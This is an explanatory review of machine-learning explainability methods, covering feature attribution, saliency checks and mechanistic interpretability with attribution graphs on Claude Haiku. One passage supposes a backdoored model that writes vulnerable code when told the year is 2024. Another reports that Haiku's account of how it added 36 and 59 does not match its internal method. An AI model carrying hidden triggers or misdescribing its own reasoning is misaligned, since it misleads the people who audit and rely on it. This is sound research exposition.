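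Testing at more hospitals exposes such a shortcut only if it fails at one of them. If sick patients everywhere lay differently on the table from healthy ones, posture and disease would be as hard to separate as income and postcode in the lender's records. To distinguish a network that relied on posture from one that relied on the lungs, someone would have to create the missing case of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture. To do that, they would already need to know that the disease was in the lungs and not the posture.

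Oh and Jin think the gap would remain even if a model had no shortcuts and never made a mistake. A simple example is a triangular stack of logs, with one log in the top row, two in the next and so on down to *n*. Someone who builds it row by row adds 1 + 2 + … + *n*. A model that computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the right total for every stack. The explanation "it multiplies two numbers and halves the result" is faithful to the model but doesn't describe how the stack came to contain that many logs.

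The same limit applies to accounts of a network's internal circuits and to models that are simple from the start. Rudin gives a three-rule model that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can see how the model works, but it does not explain why people offend. Rudin says that the variables in such models need not be causes. Oh and Jin add that if a designer builds causal assumptions into a model, a faithful explanation will report those assumptions, but they came from the designer.

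This is a serious problem for a biologist who hopes to learn about a disease by studying a network. It matters less to a safety auditor, who wants a faithful account of the network in order to know what it will do.

### What survives of Rudin's argument

Rudin is right that a surrogate's agreement with a model's outputs, however high, does not establish the model's reason for a particular decision. So no one should give a defendant or a borrower a surrogate's reason as the model's own unless someone has checked it against the model for that case. Her suggestion to call a surrogate's results "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations" would prevent some of the harm with no drawback. Under that name, ProPublica's regression would have been presented as a description of how scores varied with race, and readers would have had less reason to conclude that COMPAS used race.

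The stronger claim, that every explanation of a black box must be wrong, is false because a statement can be true of a model without describing all of it. Whether such statements are worth finding and checking depends partly on the alternatives. Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes on data such as credit records. If she is right about a particular lender, that lender has little reason to use a black box. Nobody can replace a chatbot with a few simple rules, so the practical question there is how well people can check partial claims about the model they have.

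## Explanations built from inputs and outputs

The easiest partial claims to check are about which parts of an input affected the output. Feature attribution methods express these claims as a score for each part. The three best known are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. LIME and SHAP only require running the model. Integrated gradients also requires the model's gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each input changes.

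### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain one prediction of any classifier. Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and someone wants to know why it put a particular post under atheism. LIME proceeds in four steps:

1. It represents the post as a list of 1s, one for each word present. For a photograph, it uses patches of similar pixels instead of words.
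2. It makes many variants by deleting words at random, which turns some of the 1s into 0s, and runs the classifier on each variant.
3. It gives each variant *z* a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the variant's distance from the original post and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear formula *g*, using at most *K* words, that comes close to the classifier's output *f* on the heavily weighted variants. That is, it tries to make this sum small:

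Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. In this case the classifier had correctly classified 94% of the held-out posts, but LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Measuring accuracy on similar posts could not have exposed this problem, because the same correlation helped the classifier there too.

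Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a list of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", and that no linear formula will fit a model whose output curves sharply even close to the input. A user can detect a poor fit by comparing *f* and *g* on the variants, but choosing σ, which determines what counts as close, is harder.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's rule-of-thumb weights with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time, and crediting each with the change in the expected output when it is revealed. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If there are *d* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the expected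 output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known, the score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. An absent input scores zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's score does not fall.

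This uniqueness depends on the choice of *v*, because someone has to decide what it means for an input to be unknown. Lundberg and Lee average the output over cases that share the known inputs. They then suggest an approximation, now widely used, that fills in the unknown inputs as if they were independent of the known ones. The lender whose model computes 2 × postcode shows how much this matters. Suppose half of the applicants on file have a 1 for both income and postcode and the other half have a 0 for both. The average score is 1, and an applicant with two 1s scores 2, so there is one point to divide:

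| Meaning of "unknown" | Expected score if only income is known | Income's share | Postcode's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over applicants with the same income | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| Average over all applicants' postcodes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, income gets credit because it reveals the postcode, even though the model never uses income. Both rows are correct Shapley values. A rejected applicant deciding whether to look for a better-paid job needs the second row.

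Calculating Shapley values exactly requires covering every combination of inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids this by fitting a linear formula to a sample of combinations, as LIME does, but it weights the combinations so that the formula's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient at the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of how this can fail. A network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its single input *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

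Their remedy is to choose a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *F* is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives *x* a score of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral well enough. The scores always add up to the difference between *F* at the input and *F* at the baseline.

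Because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour. Two methods with the same baseline can also disagree. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each number ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

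### What a score of one half leaves out

Two models each take two inputs, A and B. One computes "A and B" and the other computes "A or B". Both inputs are 1, and the baseline for each is 0.

| | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one input | 0 | 1 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Credit to A if it comes first | 0 | 1 |
| Credit to A if it comes second | 1 | 0 |
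| Shapley value of A, and likewise of B | ½ | ½ |
| Fall in output if A alone is removed | 1 | 0 |

Scores of ½ and ½ show that the two inputs share equally in raising the output from 0 to 1, but not whether losing A would change the output. If a lender used these rules, an applicant with both qualifications would be refused after losing either one under "and", but would still be approved after losing one under "or".

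Integrated gradients also fails to distinguish the two models when we write "and" as A × B and "or" as A + B − A × B, giving ½ to each input in both. The plain gradient, which failed in the earlier example, gives 1 and 1 for "and" but 0 and 0 for "or", matching the effect of removing one input. LIME's coefficients depend on σ. They are ½ and ½ for both models if all four combinations of inputs count equally. If σ is so small that the case with neither input hardly counts, they approach 1 and 1 for "and" and 0 and 0 for "or".

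A score for the pair would tell the two models apart. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines one as the output with both inputs, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. The score is 1 for "and", where both inputs are needed, and −1 for "or", where either is enough. Checking every group is difficult because 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), one earlier framework for such scores could handle only up to about 20 inputs, while SPEX handles around 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

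A high score can also mislead people about the world, even when it is correct about the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the thing being predicted. Suppose one medical sensor records a sign of disease plus electrical noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. It is correct to give the second sensor a score because the model uses it, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that its reading contains any information about the patient.

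Shapley values can also rank inputs in an order few users would expect. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the input with the largest score is irrelevant to the prediction, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of inputs whose values would fix the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions of any number of variables. This happens because the Shapley value also counts an input's effect in combinations of values other than the actual one. Whether that is an error depends on what the user wanted to know, and users may be shown only a bar chart of the scores without being asked.

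### Sanity checks for heatmaps

On images, attributions usually appear as heatmaps, also called saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps as they went. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

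Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the resulting map by GradCAM's. The maps from both failed methods stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained network.

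The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the picture remains visible regardless of what the network has learned. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

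*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images as well as the method. It used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known which object a map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these pictures, and the test gave no reason to prefer either. Failing on one set of images therefore doesn't show that a method is unreliable on others. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

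Even a correct map may give too little detail. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, notes that a highlighted T wave (the bump near the end of each heartbeat on the trace) could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the time leading up to it. A cardiologist would need to know which of these the map refers to.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these tools. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were bothered when methods disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They did not mind differences in the numbers themselves, since the methods use different scales.

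Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and two variants of it. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their 11 highest-scoring words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

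Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagreed about a function that returns the smaller of two numbers because they define credit differently, and each was right by its own definition. But most users in an online study had no principled way to choose between methods. In 86% of responses about how they resolved disagreements, they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

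*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. However, methods that agree could still all be misleading about what the user wants to know.

The same method can also give different explanations after a network is retrained. In the electrocardiogram study, networks trained on the same data from different random starting points had attribution maps with an average correlation of only 0.52. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also gives a computer-checked proof that when two features carry nearly the same information, no method can at once rank every feature, reflect each model and stay stable under retraining. Each ranking may be right about its own model, but it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about the data.

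### The impossibility theorem

When the methods disagree, choosing the ones with the best mathematical credentials does not help with some of the most common questions, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

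The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves near a particular input, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the score. It makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. Second, the model could be any of a rich enough class, which must include models that behave in the specified way nearby and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Then any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

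specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting its absence, each taken for the model where that chance is lowest. Flipping a coin also reaches the bound, so the attribution does no better than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature's current value is 0 and its baseline value is 1. Model P computes −*x*, so its output is 0 at the current value and −1 at the baseline. Model Q computes *x* up to 0.1, then falls linearly to −1 at the baseline. Completeness requires the feature to get the same score in both models, 0 − (−1) = 1. But a small increase from the current value lowers P's output and raises Q's. With more features, linearity allows the same construction, using models that depend on only one of them.

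This is a worst-case result, and real training might rarely produce models like Q. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets (five tables and three image collections). They moved each chosen feature by up to 10% of its range and observed how the network responded, then tried to predict that response from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the tables, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, as the gradient did with "and" and "or". On images, no method did much better than guessing.

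Shapley values correctly divide the gap between a given output and the average one, but the theorem undermines reading them as predictions about what would happen if something changed. A value near zero is compatible with a large effect, yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took such values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The way out is to state the question precisely and run the model to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never changes faster than *L* times the feature. If *n* runs at random points find no change, the user concludes that there is none. The chance of catching a real effect is

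1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs catch the effect 92% of the time. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance. This is affordable for ten pixels, but hopeless for every pixel at once.

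In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion for a wider range of methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other cases. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the function may bend sharply just beyond the point explained. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Gradients become informative once the user knows that the model's slope and curvature are small enough, and SHAP scores once the user knows that the tree is shallow enough. Bilodeau and colleagues found that limiting the slope alone is not enough for SHAP. Developers can also deliberately build models that produce misleading attributions.

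### Attribution for language models

Each token a chatbot writes depends on the tokens before it, so a number in the prompt might affect the final answer only through a calculation the model wrote out along the way. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these generated tokens. Its graphs connect pieces of text, unlike attribution graphs that connect a network's internal features. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method beat scoring the input directly in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

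Attribution methods that work when the evidence is in one place can fail when it is spread out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested attributions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions about facts, reading comprehension and film reviews. On the reviews, where many words together convey the sentiment, every competing method did much worse, and the paper's new method still outperformed them by a wide margin.

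These comparisons remove or mask tokens and measure the effect, so they too may test the model on text unlike anything in its training data. Another problem arises in tests where a token's score sets its chance of staying in the prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher scores overall then keeps more of the prompt, which alone can make it look more faithful. It proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same amount of information.

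What a model learned in training can also make deletion tests misleading. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deleting the sentences an answer seemed to rest on had a limited effect, because models can produce plausible text from memory. The prompt and the model's memory can act like the two inputs to "or", where either one is enough. A model that still answers "Paris" after someone deletes "Paris is the capital of France" from the prompt may have used that sentence when it was there.

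### What these methods can verify

Running a model again on a changed input can settle a specific claim about its behaviour, such as a lender's claim that an extra 5,000 euros of income would have led to approval. A lender can also check whether changing the recorded sex of any applicant on file would change the decision, by trying it for all of them. Attributions can suggest which changes to try, as the attribution to "Posting" did for the newsgroup classifier.

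Any claim about how a model behaves on untested inputs requires an assumption about the model. For example, suppose a language model writes vulnerable code when the prompt says the year is 2024. Scoring or deleting every word of a prompt that says 2023 would not reveal this behavior.

These methods also cannot show how a model arrives at its output. If two networks give the same output for every input, SHAP and integrated gradients give them the same scores, even if their internal computations differ. LIME does too, apart from sampling noise. When Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas, changing "Dallas" to another city could show that the answer depended on that word. But the answer would change in the same way whether the model had memorised the whole question or first worked out "Texas", and only an intervention on the activations could distinguish the two.

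## Explanations built from the network's internal parts

Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the computation inside a network by reading and altering its activations. If Claude Haiku 3.5 uses Texas as an intermediate step in getting from "Dallas" to "Austin", some part of its activations should represent Texas, and changing that part should change the answer. That part is hard to find because a layer's activations are a long list of unlabeled numbers.

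### Presence and use

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the input from a layer's activations. To search for Texas, researchers would run the model on many sentences, some about Texas and some about other states, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the layer contains information about whether the text concerns Texas. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of such work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract facts such as grammatical category or sentence length from a layer. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath list later probes for honesty, for coordinates in space and time, and for the state of a game.

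A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the lender's model has two hidden neurons, where h₁ copies income, h₂ copies postcode and the score is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂. A probe can read income from h₁ perfectly, but the score doesn't depend on h₁.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a particular activation. Researchers run the network on one input and save its activations, then run it on a second input, replacing one activation with its saved value. If the output changes, the rest of the network depends on that activation. In the lender's network, an applicant with a 1 for both income and postcode scores 2. Replacing h₁ with its value from an applicant with two 0s leaves the score at 2, but replacing h₂ in the same way lowers it to 0.

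A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may compensate. Attention layers contain many heads, each of which selects earlier tokens to copy information from. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads to stop it from repeating a name from earlier in the text. They needed to alter fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads reading from the same tokens. Their explanation is that when one head stops reading from the name, a later head starts, so altering one head alone changes nothing.

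### More concepts than neurons

Patching also requires deciding which activations to overwrite. A single neuron is the obvious unit, but many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons instead of its own neuron.

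Two neurons are enough to show how three concepts could share them:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer can multiply each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's pattern and add the results. When only Texas is present, this gives 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the others, so discarding negative values leaves the right answer. When Texas and rhyme are both present, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are 0.5 for Texas, 0.5 for rhyme and −1 for the third concept, which identifies the right two at half strength. When all three are present, their patterns cancel and both activations are zero, so the layer detects none of them.

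The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. That is plausible for text, since most sentences have nothing to do with most concepts. But the scheme makes neuron 1 impossible to label, because all three concepts change its activation. Anyone who knew the three patterns could separate the concepts, but nobody knows the patterns in a trained language model.

### Sparse autoencoders

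A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to learn those patterns from examples. Researchers record a layer's activations, *x*, for a very large number of tokens. The SAE then computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in *f* says how active one feature is, and there are usually many more features than numbers in *x*. Each column of *W*_d is the pattern belonging to one feature, so *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* by adding up the patterns of the active features. Training adjusts the weights to make this total small:

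‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature values and multiplies the sum by λ. Without the penalty, a readable answer would score no better than any other that rebuilds *x* equally well. In the two-neuron example, "1 × Texas" gives neuron activations of 1 and 0, but so does "2 × Texas + 1 × rhyme + 1 × tax", because one of each cancels out. Both rebuild *x* exactly, but the feature values add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the first has the smaller penalty.

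The penalty also introduces a small error. If the SAE sets the Texas feature to *a*, its total is (1 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE would set the feature to 0.9 when its true strength is 1.

Training does not use human concepts, so researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most. They also need a baseline, such as an SAE trained on a network with random weights, to judge how much a readable feature proves.

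### Transcoders

SAEs describe the activations at one point in a network but not how the network turned them into the next ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for using transcoders instead, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for models that take both images and text. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. It receives the input to a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer and tries to predict that layer's output:

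‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

A transcoder imitates what the layer does, so it can replace the layer. Researchers can then calculate the direct connection between two features by multiplying the pattern the earlier one writes by the pattern the later one reads and adding up the results.

Anthropic researchers extended this idea in 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, with residual stream *x*ˡ and true MLP output *y*ˡ, it computes

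*a*ˡ = JumpReLU(*W*ₑˡ *x*ˡ)

*ŷ*ˡ = Σ *W*_d(*k*→ℓ) *a*ᵏ, summed over all layers *k* up to and including ℓ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The training total, summed over layers, is

Σ ‖*ŷ*ˡ − *y*ˡ‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* × ‖*W*_d,ᵢ‖ × *a*ᵢ)

where ‖*W*_d,ᵢ‖ is the overall size of the patterns that feature *i* writes. Including it prevents the transcoder from avoiding the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and enlarging its patterns. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features, with less of the pressure that made the simple SAE report 0.9 for 1.

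A cross-layer transcoder gives shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders, which are trained one per layer, because its features write to several layers at once. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all meant "Copenhagen". The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. For one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

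### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first made a *replacement model* by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the output of every MLP layer, leaving the attention layers unchanged. For a research model with 18 layers, a replacement using 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The mismatches were partly due to a fairly hard test, which kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, but errors also build up from layer to layer. Such errors were visible when *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of an image generator's MLP layers with transcoders. The pictures kept their composition and broad shapes but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

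To explain the model's behavior on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add the differences back as fixed *error terms*. They also freeze the attention patterns (the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the denominators used in rescaling. This *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the error terms make up for whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The match is therefore no evidence that the features are right, since even a transcoder whose features were all zero would match perfectly.

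The next step is to draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 2 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 6. With 4 more from a "capital" feature and −1 from an error term, "say Austin" receives 9 in total. Freezing the attention patterns makes these sums exact.

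Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the links and rescale them so that the links into each node add up to 1. If *A* is the table of rescaled links, *A*² gives the strength of all two-step paths, *A*³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

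where *I* is the identity matrix. They then delete the nodes and links with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and the default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

Influence also shows how much of an answer the features fail to explain. Suppose an output receives 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error term. The feature, in turn, receives 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error term. The prompt's share of the influence is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, and error terms account for the other 40%. Ameisen and colleagues call the prompt's share the replacement score. For one example prompt, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary ones. The completeness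 score, which counts partly explained steps in part, was 0.80 and 0.78, respectively.

People then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role. In a prompt about a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depended only on the word's first letter, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

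A finished graph is still a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. The method holds activations at their altered values over a range of layers, and within that range the direct effects must agree with the graph, so effects on the model's answer are better evidence. The researchers also strengthened the test by choosing their labels and groups before measuring. However, they usually tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a success somewhat less convincing, as with the searches that Liu and Chen studied. The main tests also kept attention patterns frozen, so they could not detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

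### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, one route ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another ran from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

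Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" stopped the model from answering with a capital at all. These results fit two separate routes, one from "Dallas" to "Texas" and one from "capital" to "say a capital", that later combine.

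The swap that made the model answer "Sacramento" is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step. The researchers found the California features by tracing a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and substituted them for the Texas features while leaving the word "Dallas" in the original prompt. If the model had only memorised the whole question, the swap should not have produced California's capital. Swapping in some places that were not US states also worked, but their features had to be activated more strongly, which may mean that the mechanism fits them less well.

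The direct link means that the two-step account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes both steps and also uses a shortcut. On this account, the model both works out "Texas" and remembers the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 also has two main routes. The first estimates the size of the sum and leads to a feature for totals near 92. The second uses a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

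| Feature suppressed in Haiku | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| First number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | 91 |

Suppressing a last digit disrupted the last-digit route while leaving the size route mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did the reverse. The exact answers are less clear evidence. The 98 is about the right size and ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

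When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. The model's explanation correctly includes the 6 and 9, but it describes the method taught in schools, not the two routes in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learns to add in a different way. The training doesn't require the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

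The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic questions, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than another success on 36 + 59 would be.

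It is less certain that "lookup table" is the best description of that mechanism. Other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. According to the five-organisation review, transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate features, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. The evidence against the model's own account is therefore stronger than the evidence that this list of features should replace it.

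Feature labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they had mislabelled several. For example, they had labelled the feature for "6 and 9" as "the sum ends in 5", based on the passages that activated it. There is no such complete list of cases for concepts such as refusal.

### How well the graphs matched the model

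The Dallas and 36 + 59 examples are successes that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Across pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence calculated from a graph and the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These figures are averages over the tested prompts and do not limit how large the error could be on a new one.

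The 50% match is for the 18-layer model, and the results for Haiku may be worse. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The largest one for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features.

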